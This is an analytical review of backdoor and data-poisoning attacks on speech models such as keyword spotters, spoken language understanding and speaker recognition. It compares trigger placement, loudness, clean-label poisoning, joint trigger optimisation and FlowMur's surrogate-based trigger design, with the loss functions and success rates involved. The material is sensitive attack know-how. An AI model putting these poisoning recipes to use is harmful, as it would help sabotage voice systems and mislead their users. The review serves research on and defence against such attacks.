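Lan and colleagues used this attack as a baseline for their own optimised trigger, which did far better. They used the whistle to poison 70% of the target class and kept the labels unchanged. They call the original version NBA, for natural backdoor attack. In a second version, NBA-D, they placed the whistle at a random offset in each poisoned clip. The whistle lasted half the clip on the two keyword datasets. They later repeated the comparison on longer commands and on speaker recognition, where the model identifies the speaker.

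| Task | Clip length | Whistle length | Fixed offset | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, 10 words | 1 s | 0.5 s | 36.17% | 56.65% |
| Persian football keywords, 8 classes | 1.25 s | 0.625 s | 25.76% | 56.33% |
| Longer English commands, 8 classes | about 2 to 4 s | 1.5 s | 9.19% | 43.59% |
| Speaker recognition, 10 speakers | 3 to over 10 s | 2.5 s | 14.43% | 59.49% |

Random placement did better than fixed placement in all four comparisons, by 20 to 45 percentage points, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. On Speech Commands, the model scored 97.11% with the random whistle, 97.00% with the fixed one and 97.15% with no attack. These are the best-controlled comparisons available, since the sound, the labels and the share of poisoned clips stay the same in each. However, Lan and colleagues don't report a significance test for random against fixed placement, only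 tests comparing their own trigger with the random whistle.

The bigger problem is that they don't say where they put the whistle when they tested the fixed version. If they tested it at the offset used in training, then 36% means the network barely learned the whistle even in its usual place, and random placement somehow taught it better. If they tested it at random offsets, the 36% is an average over all the positions the whistle might take, including many where the network had never trained on it. *Source code of FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) doesn't settle the question, because it gives instructions only for its own trigger.

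The results fit random test offsets better. On Speech Commands, where the whistle can move by half a second, the fixed version succeeded 36% of the time. On the Persian keywords, where it can move slightly further, the rate was 26%. On the two tasks with longer recordings, where it can often move by a second or more, the rates were 9% and 14%. The random version shows no such decline and did best on speaker recognition, so longer recordings don't seem to be harder to attack in general. If the fixed whistle had stayed at its training offset during testing, the extra room should not have mattered. This is only a guess about what Lan and colleagues did, because there are just four tasks and they differ in other ways.

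Even with random placement during poisoning, the whistle failed on roughly 40% or more of clips. For an attacker who plays it at an unknown moment, it works better than a fixed-offset trigger, but it is still far from working at any offset.

### Why the two versions converge

Lan and colleagues also varied the whistle's length from a tenth of the clip to the whole clip. Longer whistles were more successful with both random and fixed placement, and the gap between the two closed at the longest lengths. The gap has to close because a trigger of length l in a clip of length n has only n − l + 1 possible offsets. When l equals n, the only offset is 0, so random and fixed placement are the same.

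The gap narrows before that point because any two placements of a long whistle overlap. The average distance between two random offsets is a third of the available range.

| Whistle in a 1 s clip | Range of offsets | Average distance between two random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.17 s |
| 0.8 s | 0.2 s | 0.07 s |

Two random placements of a 0.1-second whistle overlap only about one time in five. Two placements of a half-second whistle always overlap, though only barely at the extremes, and on average they share two thirds of their length. If the whistle's pitch is fairly steady, the network also receives much the same input in the shared part. The standard test of Lan and colleagues uses a trigger half as long as the clip, so it is quite easy for a trigger placed at a fixed offset during poisoning. It provides little evidence of how much random placement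 would help a trigger as short as the birdsong.

### A car horn that worked best at the start

Random placement did worse than a fixed position in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024). The attack targeted a spoken language understanding (SLU) system, which turns a spoken command into a structured intent, such as the action "activate" or "deactivate". The trigger was a short car horn, meant to make the model output "deactivate" when someone had asked it to activate something. The attackers left the labels unchanged. Before adding the horn, they altered each poisoned clip with faint noise, computed to make the clip resemble an "activate" command to a similar model. Clean-label poisoning is usually weak because the network can rely on the spoken word, and the noise prevents this.

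| Position of the horn | 1% of eligible clips poisoned | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.8% | 84.3% | 79.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Random | 2.3% | 47.4% | 5.1% | 94.7% | 6.0% | 57.3% |
| End | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 98.8% | 18.9% | 17.4% |

Placing the horn at the start worked best at every poisoning rate. The proposed explanation is that the model outputs the parts of the intent in sequence, so a horn at the start lines up with the action, the part under attack. A keyword spotter that gives one label to the whole clip has no such sequence for the trigger to line up with.

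However, the random row falls from 94.7% to 6.0% when the attacker poisons twice as many clips, which placement can't explain. The attack's results vary greatly between training runs. One of the best low-rate attacks, with 1.5% of eligible clips poisoned, reached 99.3% in the original run, but ten repetitions averaged 71.7% with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. At 10% poisoning, the repetitions were much steadier, averaging 93.5%, and the table shows hardly any difference between the three placements at that rate. Placing the trigger at the start worked best at all six rates, which is some evidence that it is better for this system, but the size of the advantage is unclear.

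The result may not contradict the whistle experiment. If the horn was in the same place in training and testing, the first row measures how well the model learns a trigger whose position the attacker can choose. If the guess about the whistle experiment's test offsets is right, that comparison measures how well a trigger works when the attacker can't choose its position. A fixed trigger can easily do better than a randomly placed one in the first case and worse in the second.

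### Clicks in speaker recognition

The highest success rates for random placement come from speaker recognition. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that identifies which of 5,994 people is speaking. Their triggers were the clicks of pens, keyboards and computer mice, each 220 milliseconds long and added at a random position in the recording. They chose random positions partly because the attacker doesn't control how the victim slices long recordings into training segments, so a trigger at a fixed point in the recording would end up at varying points in the segments anyway.

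For a single target, the researchers picked 250 speakers, added a click to 20% of those speakers' segments and relabelled these segments as the target. This poisoned only 0.85% of the training data. They then repeated the attack with up to 50 targets in the same model, each with its own click. In one set of experiments, the click was always as loud as the average speech in the training data (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels). In the other, they varied the ratio between −3 and +3 decibels during training and tested at three fixed levels.

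| Targets | Trained and tested at 0 dB: average (lowest to highest) | Varied in training, tested at −3 dB | At 0 dB | At +3 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 84.8% | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 83.7% (79.3 to 90.3) | 77.2% | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 72.3% (53.8 to 93.8) | 66.7% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| 20 | 75.4% (53.2 to 93.3) | 69.8% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| 50 | 66.0% (50.3 to 93.2) | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.1% |

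The signs in the loudness columns are confusing. Fortier and colleagues describe their method using the usual definition, in which +3 decibels means a quieter click, but they interpret the higher success at +3 as showing that louder clicks work better. The sign is most likely reversed in the results, since it would be odd for a quieter trigger to work better. Either way, success varies by at most about nine points across the whole range.

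Each click had between 1,000 and 1,070 poisoned segments in all attacks with up to 20 targets, so a drop in examples per click does not explain the decline with more targets over that range. With 50 targets, each click had only about 410. Some clicks are much better triggers than others, and the single-target figure comes from one click, which may have been a good one.

Position does not seem to be the difficulty either. Fortier and colleagues also trained a model with 20 targets that all shared the same click. The model chose the intended target in 5.1% of tests, about the rate expected from a random choice among 20, and one of the other 19 in another 94.7%. So it responded to the click in nearly every recording, wherever the click fell. However, that click had 20 times as many poisoned segments as the others, so the result does not show that a small number of examples would be enough.

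Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 92.17% without an attack to 92.14% with one target and 91.05% with 50.

### Labels, loudness and task

A single click at random positions succeeded 97.5% of the time, while the randomly placed whistle never reached 60%. Labels are an obvious possible explanation, since a network is less likely to learn the trigger under clean-label poisoning. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* compares changed and unchanged labels using the same horn at the same loudness. With 5% of eligible clips poisoned, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time with changed labels and 21.0% with unchanged ones. From 10% upwards, both were above 94%. Lan and colleagues poisoned a much larger share than that, but they didn't add the computed noise that makes the speech less useful to the network, so unchanged labels may still have lowered their success rate.

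Loudness could explain just as much. In a clean-label version of the horn attack with 10% of eligible clips poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the horn at 20 decibels in both training and testing, 90.5% at 30 and 3.8% at 40 (higher figures mean a quieter horn). The clicks were at about 0 decibels, as loud as the speech. Lan and colleagues used 30 decibels by default, but it isn't clear that they applied this to the whistle. If they did, the whistle had about a five-hundredth of the average power of the speech while it played. Their listening test suggests the whistle was at least noticeable. Volunteers judged 78.4% of the untouched clips to be clean, but only 19.5% of those with the fixed whistle and 18% of those with the random one.

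The task looks less important. With the same kind of trigger, unchanged labels and random placement, Lan and colleagues got 56.65% on Speech Commands and 59.49% on speaker recognition, so moving from words to speakers didn't bring success close to that of the clicks. Still, their speaker model had to distinguish only ten people, and Fortier and colleagues used a different network, ECAPA-TDNN, which pools its features over time before identifying the speaker. In the large pooled keyword spotter of Koffas and colleagues, a tone trained at one position worked at all three positions tested. The clicks might have done the same. Fortier and colleagues didn't train a version with the click at a fixed position, so their results show that random placement is compatible with a high success rate, but not that it was necessary.

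The whistle and click studies used different labels, loudness, networks, sounds and sound lengths, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. Separating the effect of the labels from that of placement would require poisoning the same keyword spotter with one sound at one loudness, in all four combinations of fixed or random offsets and changed or unchanged labels, and then testing each model across the whole range of offsets.

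## Training the trigger and the model together: the attack of Shi and colleagues

The whistle, the horn and the clicks were ordinary recordings, and the attackers chose only where to put them and how loud to make them. An attacker who controls training can also adjust the sound itself along with the network, until the network responds to it at almost any offset. Shi and colleagues did this after finding that a shift of a twentieth of a second cut the success rate of their fixed birdsong from 98% to 4%. Theirs was the first audio backdoor designed to work at any position, and *GDBack* (2026), an attack on speaker identification, cites it for that. Much of their method comes from an earlier attack that didn't use a backdoor.

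### A sound that fools an untouched model

In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) created half-second sounds, called adversarial sounds, that change how an ordinary model classifies live speech. The attacker doesn't tamper with training, but must know the finished model's weights to search for a sound that exploits them. Four of the five researchers later worked with Shi on the backdoor.

The attacker can't know when the victim will speak, so the search has to allow for any offset. In the notation used earlier for poisoned clips, it looks for the sound δ that minimises

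the average over x and τ of [ L(f(Add(x, δ, τ)), c) + α‖δ‖ ]

L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the target class c a low score. The second term penalises loud sounds, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The offset τ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − l. A half-second sound in a one-second clip at 16 kHz has 8,001 possible offsets.

Calculating the loss at every offset would take far too long, so the algorithm draws one offset at random, mixes the sound into each training clip at that offset, and changes the sound slightly after each clip to reduce the loss. Then it draws another offset and goes through the clips again. Later passes tend to reverse a change that helps at 0.1 seconds but hurts at 0.4, so the sound gradually acquires features that work at most offsets.

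Li, Wu and colleagues tested this on TensorFlow's small convolutional keyword spotter, which recognised ten commands with 89.0% accuracy. They made a separate sound for each of the 90 pairs of spoken word and target word. They added each sound to 20 test clips, shifting its position in one-millisecond steps, which produced 900,000 mixtures. The average attack success rate was 96.8%, and the lowest was 86.1%, for turning "stop" into "on".

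A millisecond step is much finer than the spacing in the birdsong test, which had only six offsets. But the published figures average over all the offsets for each pair, so they might not show a narrow range of offsets where the trigger fails.

The attack has two limitations that a backdoor might avoid. Li, Wu and colleagues fitted each sound to recordings of one spoken word, so an attacker who wants to turn "stop" into "go" has to know that the victim will say "stop". The sounds also have to be fairly long. In a test of durations from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, the success rate rose steeply with duration and was reliably above 90% only for sounds longer than 0.2 seconds.

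### Fitting the sound and the network to each other

In the flattened network described earlier, a sound that adds the pattern g(k) at time step t contributes Σₖ w(t, k) g(k) to a unit in the dense layer. For the trigger to work at any offset, these contributions have to favour the target class at every t. Changing the model could help because it changes the weights w(t, k).

With the fixed birdsong, the attacker didn't change g, and training fitted the weights to it only at the time steps where it occurred. In *AdvPulse* the attacker can't change the weights and has to find a single g that works with them at every time step. A short sound gives the attacker little to adjust, so such a g may not exist. Joint training changes both g and the weights, so the sound moves towards patterns that the network can easily learn, while the network learns to respond to them at every time step.

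Shi and colleagues combine three goals in the quantity they minimise. In outline, it is

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(Add(x, δ, τ)), c) + λ Σ D(h(x, τ_in), h(x, τ_out))

The first term is the normal classification loss, which compares the model's output for a clean clip x with the true label y. It keeps the model accurate on clean speech. Without it, the network could meet the attacker's goal by predicting c for every clip.

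The second term, the attack loss, is small when the model assigns a clip containing the trigger to the target class. Training redraws the offset τ in each epoch (one pass through the training data), so a clip that appears in 50 epochs carries the trigger at about 50 different offsets.

The third term penalises differences between the network's internal representations of a clip when the trigger is inside the speech and when it is outside. Here h(x, τ) is the representation of clip x with the trigger at offset τ, a list of numbers from which the network calculates the class scores. D measures the difference between the lists for a trigger inside the speech (τ_in) and outside it (τ_out), and λ sets how heavily training penalises that difference.

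Training changes the network's weights to reduce all three terms. The sound δ affects only the second and third, so those two shape it.

Shi and colleagues also keep the trigger similar to a recording of birdsong, so that people will mistake it for an ordinary background sound, and they simulate room echoes during training. Both ideas were already in *AdvPulse*, which used 218 measured room responses (recordings of how a room changes a sound on its way to the microphone) and 92 samples of background noise.

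### When the trigger lands on the word

Overlap with speech would be a problem even for a network that treated every time step alike. Let S be the energy of the speech in one frequency band during one frame, and T the energy of the trigger. The network's input for that band is about log S without the trigger and about log(S + T) with it. The trigger therefore changes the input by

log(S + T) − log S = log(1 + T/S)

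Suppose T is 1. The trigger raises the input by 4.6 in a quiet pause where S is 0.01, but by only about 0.1 during a vowel where S is 10. The same sound has an effect nearly 50 times smaller during the vowel. Global pooling can't correct for this, because the difference is already there before the first layer.

Whether the trigger overlaps with the word depends on when the person starts speaking as well as on the trigger's offset. A trigger at 0.4 seconds may fall in the middle of "left" in one recording and in the silence before the word in another.

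Random placement puts the trigger on the word in some training clips and beside it in others, but the network may still learn the easier case well and the harder one poorly. The penalty pushes the network to represent a clip in nearly the same way in both cases. A network that did not respond to the trigger would also make the penalty small, so the penalty is useful only together with the attack loss.

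The penalty can also change the trigger's sound. The ratio T/S matters in each band, and a vowel doesn't fill every band equally, so a trigger with its energy in bands where speech is weak would stand out even while someone is talking. The optimisation may well find such sounds, although the need to resemble birdsong limits how much it can change the trigger.

In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that networks can detect a short sound over loud speech. One of their attacks raises the pitch of a whole recording and then inserts a short, high-pitched signal at its loudest point. Raising the pitch alone succeeded 73% to 86% of the time on four keyword spotters, and adding the signal increased this to between 90% and 96%. This attack doesn't suit live speech, because the attacker needs the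 recording first to change its pitch and find the loudest point.

*AdvPulse* includes a small experiment on the same question in speaker recognition. Li, Wu and colleagues optimised two sounds of about 0.16 seconds, one to play over speech and one to play in a pause, and both fooled the model. Shi and colleagues instead need a single trigger that works in both places.

### Results on prepared clips

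In their main test, Shi and colleagues used a 0.1-second trigger and poisoned 10% of the training clips. They then added the trigger to each test clip at 100 random offsets. The attack success rate was between 98.96% and 99.99% across three speech-command models, each tested with 10 and with 30 commands.

These success rates are averages over offsets, but they are so high that they leave little room for a range of offsets where the trigger never works. A 0.1-second trigger can start anywhere in the first 0.9 seconds of a one-second clip. Even in the worst of the six cases, the attack failed 1.04% of the time. If all those failures came from one such range, it would be about 9 milliseconds long.

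When the trigger fell inside the speech, it succeeded about 93% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. A half-second word would completely cover a 0.1-second trigger at about 44% of the possible offsets. If 7% of those attempts failed, the overall success rate could be no higher than about 97%, which is below all six reported results. The 93% therefore probably comes from a separate, harder test. Either way, an attacker whose trigger lands on the word should expect a somewhat lower success rate than those six results.

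Cai and colleagues used the attack as a baseline for their own. They ran it on four models with 1% of the clips poisoned, a tenth of the rate in the main test. They used "left" as the target and averaged the results of three runs.

| Model | Success, 10 words | Clean accuracy, 10 words (without attack) | Success, 30 words | Clean accuracy, 30 words (without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.23% | 93.54% (93.68%) | 95.04% | 92.51% (92.62%) |
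| ResNet-18 | 96.43% | 94.32% (95.11%) | 98.34% | 93.21% (95.20%) |
| KWT (a transformer) | 96.24% | 90.21% (91.35%) | 94.21% | 90.62% (91.13%) |
| EAT (an end-to-end model) | 97.32% | 93.21% (93.33%) | 92.12% | 94.33% (94.51%) |

The attack reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in six of the eight cases and by 2.0 points at most. A customer would have trouble noticing the drop without a clean model to compare against.

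The attack can succeed more than nine times in ten with far less than 10% poisoning. But Cai and colleagues don't say at which offsets they tested the trigger, so their success rates are weak evidence that it stays position-independent at the lower poisoning rate. They also tried an unoptimised ultrasonic tone of 0.1 seconds, which beat the optimised trigger in seven of the eight cases. Random placement should have favoured the optimised trigger, which was designed for it, unless these networks respond to a steady tone wherever it falls. Cai and colleagues may therefore not have varied the triggers' positions much.

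*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also uses the attack as a baseline and reports high success. It attributes this to the strong changes such triggers make at particular times and frequencies in the spectrogram.

In a listening test by Cai and colleagues, ten people heard five poisoned clips from each attack and judged whether they sounded natural. They rated all of the untouched clips as natural but none of the clips with Shi and colleagues' trigger, which Shi and colleagues call unnoticeable. Five clips is a small sample, and a birdsong that sounds odd in a one-second recording of "left" might go unnoticed near an open window. The result matters more for poisoning a dataset, where someone may listen to the clips, than for playing the trigger in a room.

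### Live speech

Shi and colleagues also tested the trigger on live speech from four people, at offsets from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. They report an average success rate above 99% in both their physical and digital tests. The fixed birdsong had failed at these same offsets, so the improvement is easy to see. However, the offsets cover less than half of the possible range and leave out triggers that start late in the clip.

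The earlier adversarial sounds, which needed no backdoor, had worked nearly as well on live speech. Li, Wu and colleagues installed their keyword spotter on a Google Pixel phone and asked four people to say three commands each, ten times per command. They played the adversarial sound from a nearby laptop in one round and from a loudspeaker a metre away in the other. The sound failed in 3 of 240 attempts. Without it, the phone recognised more than 95% of the commands correctly.

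The attack worked even when the trigger was quieter than the person speaking. With one participant's voice measuring 60 to 62 decibels at the phone, it succeeded in all 50 attempts with the trigger at 55 decibels and in 47 of 50 at 50 decibels. At 45 decibels, close to the background noise of the room, it succeeded in 32 of 50. The ultrasonic trigger had worked only in silence in its phone test.

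An attack can therefore achieve a high success rate on live speech with uncertain timing without a backdoor. Joint training makes the trigger a fifth as long and independent of which word the victim says. However, it requires the attacker to control the training, whereas the adversarial attack requires only the finished model's weights.

Both tests used individual commands. Random trigger positions in separate clips do not reproduce a continuous stream, where many overlapping windows contain the trigger.

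### Why did it do so much better than the birdsong?

The obvious comparison is with the fixed birdsong from the preliminary experiment, but several things changed between the two.

| | Fixed birdsong | Final attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clips poisoned | 0.5% | 10% |
| Sound | Recorded birdsong | Optimised to resemble birdsong |
| Offset during training | Always 0.05 s | Redrawn each epoch |
| Penalty for speech overlap | No | Yes |
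| Success away from 0.05 s | 1% to 5% | At least 98.96% on average |

No published experiment appears to change these one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. A large part of the improvement may come from moving the birdsong around and using 20 times as many clips, rather than from the optimised trigger.

More clips alone are unlikely to be enough. The network already learned the birdsong at the training offset from 32 clips, with 98% success, and adding 600 more at the same offset would mostly train the same weights again. More clips probably matter once the offset varies, because they then have to cover the whole range.

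Random placement is a stronger candidate. It was enough for the single click that Fortier and colleagues used, which was an ordinary recording, but not for the whistle.

Optimising the sound can also help, since *AdvPulse* reached 96.8% without any poisoning. It is therefore unclear how much of the final attack's success depends on the backdoor. A sound optimised against one network might partly fool a clean network of the same design, in which case removing the backdoor by retraining would not fully remove the threat. Playing the finished trigger to a clean model would measure this effect.

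The closest thing to a direct test comes from a later attack by Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*. Six of its seven authors also worked on the 2022 attack. They write that the attack becomes much less effective when the trigger's position in use differs from its positions in the training clips, even if the attacker varied the position during training. They give no figures with this statement, and their own results don't show much of a difference.

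Shi and colleagues tested their trigger in two ways. In the poisoning version, they fixed the trigger beforehand and added it at random positions to 5% of the training clips, and the victim then trained the model normally. In the joint version, they optimised the trigger and model together, penalising differences between the model's outputs for shifted copies of the trigger. Both versions used the small convolutional network from TensorFlow's audio tutorial, the kind of network on which the fixed birdsong had failed.

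| Test | Poisoning with random shifts | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, 30 words | 99.67% | 99.33% |
| Live speech, no simulated echoes in training | 38% | 42% |
| Live speech, simulated echoes in training | 68% | 74% |

The live-speech figures are averages over three people and two distances. Training the trigger and model together made no difference to the digital result and added about five points on live speech. Simulating echoes added about 30 points with or without joint training, so it mattered far more, at least for this trigger.

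There are two reasons not to apply this directly to the birdsong. First, Zhang and colleagues play an inaudible trigger in a continuous loop, so each recording contains part of the loop no matter when the person starts speaking. Timing is a harder problem for a single 0.1-second sound, so joint training might help it more. Second, the jointly trained trigger was about 50 decibels quieter than the poisoning one in the digital test. Joint training may therefore have produced a much less audible trigger at the same success rate, a benefit that success rates don't measure.

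The live results are also well below the 99% that Shi and colleagues report for physical tests. An inaudible trigger has much less energy than an audible birdsong, which probably explains much of the gap.

The most useful missing experiment would add the original, unoptimised birdsong to 10% of the clips at random offsets. If it succeeded nearly as often as the final trigger, an attacker could get most of the benefit by contributing files to a dataset, without controlling the training. If it succeeded only 60% or so of the time, much of the final trigger's success would come from the optimisation. Repeating the test with the birdsong placed 0.05 seconds into every poisoned clip would show whether the higher poisoning rate helps at all when the trigger's position is fixed.

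## Optimising a trigger without access to the victim's model: FlowMur

An attacker who can only contribute training files has to finish the trigger before the victim's model exists, so they cannot use joint training, which adjusts the trigger and the network together. In FlowMur, an attack by Lan and colleagues, the attacker trains a separate model, optimises the trigger against it, and relies on the victim's model to respond in much the same way.

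This attacker can read and alter the clips of the target class but leaves their labels alone. The attacker sees no other clips from the victim's dataset and doesn't know what kind of network the victim will use. They do know the model's purpose, such as recognising spoken commands, and have enough computing power to train models. Later, they can play a sound near the victim's device. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts audio backdoors by what the attacker controls. It puts FlowMur among the attacks that only poison data, and the attack of Shi and colleagues among those that also control training.

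The closest precedent is *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), an attack on image classifiers that also limits the attacker to the target class and some related images from elsewhere. Clean-label poisoning creates only a weak link between an arbitrary trigger and the target class, so such a trigger worked on CIFAR-10 only when they poisoned around 70% of the class. *Narcissus* instead optimises the trigger so that a network classifies it as part of the target class. When they poisoned 0.05% of the training images in the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the model assigned 85.81% of test images with the trigger to the target class, compared with at most 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks at the same poisoning share.

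The same reasoning applies to speech. If the trigger has some of the features networks use to recognise "stop", training strengthens the response to those features, so the trigger becomes more effective as the network learns the word.

### A stand-in for the victim's model

The attacker's model is called a surrogate. For Speech Commands, Lan and colleagues gave the victim 35,628 clips of ten words and the attacker 61,155 clips of the other 25. They added the victim's target-class clips to the attacker's collection so the surrogate could also learn the target word. For the Persian football keywords, the victim had eight classes and the attacker had the other ten.

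The surrogate therefore never trains on nine of the ten words the trigger has to override. The attack can still work because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. Even a small collection was enough to reach an attack success rate of 99.74% when the attacker had five words and the victim had 30. In that case, 70% of one class was only about 2.3% of the victim's data. The success rate was 95.83% when the attacker had four football keywords and the victim had 14.

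However, the attacker's words came from the same dataset as the victim's, with the same recording process and probably many of the same speakers. Zeng and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attacker's extra images came from a different dataset. The FlowMur experiments don't cover an attacker who collects speech from another source, such as online videos, and whose surrogate might therefore resemble the victim's model less closely.

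### One trigger for all offsets

With the surrogate trained, the attacker looks for the trigger δ that minimises

Σₓ Σ_τ L(fₛ(Add(x, δ, τ)), c), with τ running from 0 to n − l

Here fₛ is the surrogate, x runs over the attacker's clips, and L is the loss, as before. Each sample of δ must stay between −ε and ε, where ε is a small number that limits the trigger's loudness.

The surrogate has no backdoor, and its weights stay fixed during this search, so the search is close to the one in *AdvPulse*, except that the attacker owns the surrogate. Lan and colleagues don't report how often the finished trigger works on a clean version of the victim's model, so it is unclear how much of FlowMur's success depends on poisoning.

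Calculating the whole sum for a half-second trigger would require mixing it into about 65,000 clips at 8,001 offsets each, or some 520 million mixtures for each small change to the trigger. Like *AdvPulse*, the algorithm instead adjusts the trigger after each clip, using one random offset.

This works because the single draw is right on average. Let g(τ) be the gradient of the loss for one clip with the trigger at offset τ, which gives the direction in which to adjust the trigger. If every offset is equally likely, the expected gradient is

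E[g(τ)] = [g(0) + g(1) + … + g(n − l)] / (n − l + 1)

The numerator is the gradient of the full sum for that clip, and the denominator is a constant that affects only the step size. One draw may push the trigger in a poor direction, but these errors mostly cancel over many small steps. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this method for images in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), calling it Expectation Over Transformation. They drew a new rotation, shift, scale and brightness at each step, and the finished images fooled a classifier under 96.4% of random transformations on average.

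Lan and colleagues make 1,000 passes through the data, so each of the 8,001 offsets comes up about 8,000 times. Far fewer draws might be enough, because neighbouring offsets are almost interchangeable. Their program computes features on frames that start 32 milliseconds apart, and moving the trigger by one sample, a sixteenth of a millisecond, barely changes the features. The algorithm also draws a new offset for every clip, whereas *AdvPulse* kept the same offset for a whole pass. This makes it less likely that one adjustment improves the trigger at one position and the next undoes that improvement to suit another.

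Minimising the summed loss doesn't guarantee that the trigger works at every offset. An attacker could minimise the highest loss instead, but the search would be harder.

### Adding the trigger to the victim's data

The attacker then adds the finished trigger to some of the target-class clips, at a random offset in each. By default, Lan and colleagues poison 70% of the class, which is about 1,600 training clips in the ten-word Speech Commands task, or 7% of the training data if the classes are equal in size. The victim trains on these clips as usual.

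A trigger that goes unnoticed in a noisy recording can stand out in a quiet one, so the attacker scales it to each clip. The scaling factor is

s = 10^(−SNR/20) · ‖x‖ / ‖δ‖

where SNR is the chosen signal-to-noise ratio and ‖x‖ is the square root of the clip's total energy. The attacker adds sδ instead of δ. If one volunteer's "stop" has ten times the amplitude of another's, the trigger in that clip is also ten times larger. Xin and colleagues, by contrast, multiplied their natural sounds by the same factor in every clip.

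Twenty volunteers listened to a mix of untouched and poisoned clips. They judged 32% of the poisoned clips to be clean at 20 decibels, 68% at 30 and 72% at 40, compared with 78.4% of the untouched ones. The attack success rate started to fall above 30 decibels, so the default of 30 is about as quiet as the trigger can be without lowering that rate. At 50 decibels, the rate dropped sharply on the football keywords, which people had recorded in noisy places.

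Poisoning 70% of a class would be difficult in practice, because Speech Commands has more than 2,600 speakers and no single contributor could supply most of the recordings of a word. But Lan and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 100% of the class and report success above 80% even at low rates. Ten percent of the class would be about 230 clips, or 1% of the training data, which someone submitting files to a crowdsourced dataset could much more plausibly supply.

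Poisoning the entire class sharply reduced clean accuracy, because the network never trained on the target word without the trigger. Clean accuracy fell less with FlowMur than with the whistle attacks. Random offsets may have helped, since the trigger covers a different part of the word in each clip and leaves the rest intact.

### Success on prepared clips

With the default settings, FlowMur succeeded 99.83% of the time on Speech Commands and 98.29% on the football keywords. The randomly placed whistle succeeded less than 57% of the time on both. FlowMur's clean accuracy was 97.24% on Speech Commands and 97.75% on the football keywords, compared with 97.15% and 97.80% without an attack.

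The choice of spoken word and target word made little difference to the attack's success. Lan and colleagues tested every pair. On Speech Commands, one of the 90 pairs had a success rate of 93.75% and all the others were above 95%. On the football keywords, 48 of the 56 pairs were above 95% and only one was below 90%.

These are averages, with no breakdown by offset. If the test offsets were random, an average of 99.83% means the trigger could always fail in at most a very small range of offsets. But like the half-second whistle, the trigger can move only a little within the clip, so this is a much easier test of position-independence than one with a 0.1-second sound.

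The researchers tried all 16 combinations of four architectures to measure how much the attacker loses by not knowing the victim's network. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on Speech Commands, then on the football keywords.

| Victim's network | Small convolutional surrogate | Large convolutional surrogate | ResNet surrogate | Recurrent surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 99.06% / 99.10% | 99.33% / 99.95% | 99.67% / 98.10% | 95.87% / 86.71% |
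| Large convolutional | 99.83% / 98.29% | 99.87% / 99.90% | 99.83% / 96.48% | 97.34% / 92.57% |
| ResNet | 99.95% / 98.24% | 99.92% / 97.29% | 99.94% / 98.90% | 96.88% / 91.71% |
| Recurrent | 93.68% / 78.33% | 92.85% / 92.57% | 93.95% / 86.10% | 93.09% / 91.43% |

(The text of the paper gives 89.72% as the lowest result on Speech Commands, which doesn't match the 92.85% in its table.)

Among the convolutional networks, including ResNet, guessing the wrong architecture barely reduced the attack's success on Speech Commands and reduced it by at most a few points on the football keywords. The attack was weaker when either the victim or the surrogate was a recurrent network. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the different building blocks of recurrent and convolutional networks. That mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because on Speech Commands a recurrent surrogate reached only 93.09%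 against a recurrent victim, about the same as the convolutional surrogates did.

Recurrent networks may simply be harder to backdoor. The LSTMs attacked with ultrasonic pulses and with natural sounds also needed more poisoned clips than the convolutional networks. The mismatch did seem to matter on the football keywords, since the success rate against the recurrent victim ranged from 78.33% to 92.57% depending on the surrogate.

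Longer commands were also harder to attack, and FlowMur succeeded on them 89.05% of the time. The researchers used 18 phrases, such as "put on the music", from another dataset, giving eight to the victim and ten to the attacker. The dataset had only about 100 recordings of each phrase, so they added copies with altered volume, pitch and speed. The recordings last roughly two to four seconds and the trigger lasted 1.5, so the trigger could move by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Clean accuracy was 94.06%, against 94.50% without an attack.

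The speaker-recognition test is evidence against attributing the lower rate to the trigger's extra room to move. Those recordings last from three to more than ten seconds, so a 2.5-second trigger could often move much further, and it still succeeded 98.20% of the time. The small number of original recordings may have mattered more. The tasks also differ in that a speaker's voice is present throughout a recording, while two commands may differ in only one word.

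### Why a tenth of a second is too short

Lan and colleagues tested their own trigger at the same range of lengths as the whistle. Longer triggers worked better. The optimised trigger did worse than the randomly placed whistle at the shortest length (0.1 seconds for Speech Commands and 0.125 seconds for the football keywords) but better at every greater length.

They explain that a network can learn even a very short whistle because the sound is distinctive, while a shorter optimised trigger has to work at more positions. This fits Athalye and colleagues' finding that making an image robust to a wider range of transformations usually requires a larger change to the image.

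However, the number of positions can't be the main reason. Shortening the trigger from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds less than doubles the number of offsets, from 8,001 to 14,401, and the whistle has to work at the same 14,401. The number of adjustable samples changes much more, falling from 8,000 to 1,600. *AdvPulse* reports a similar limit for sounds optimised against a model with fixed weights, which were reliable only above 0.2 seconds.

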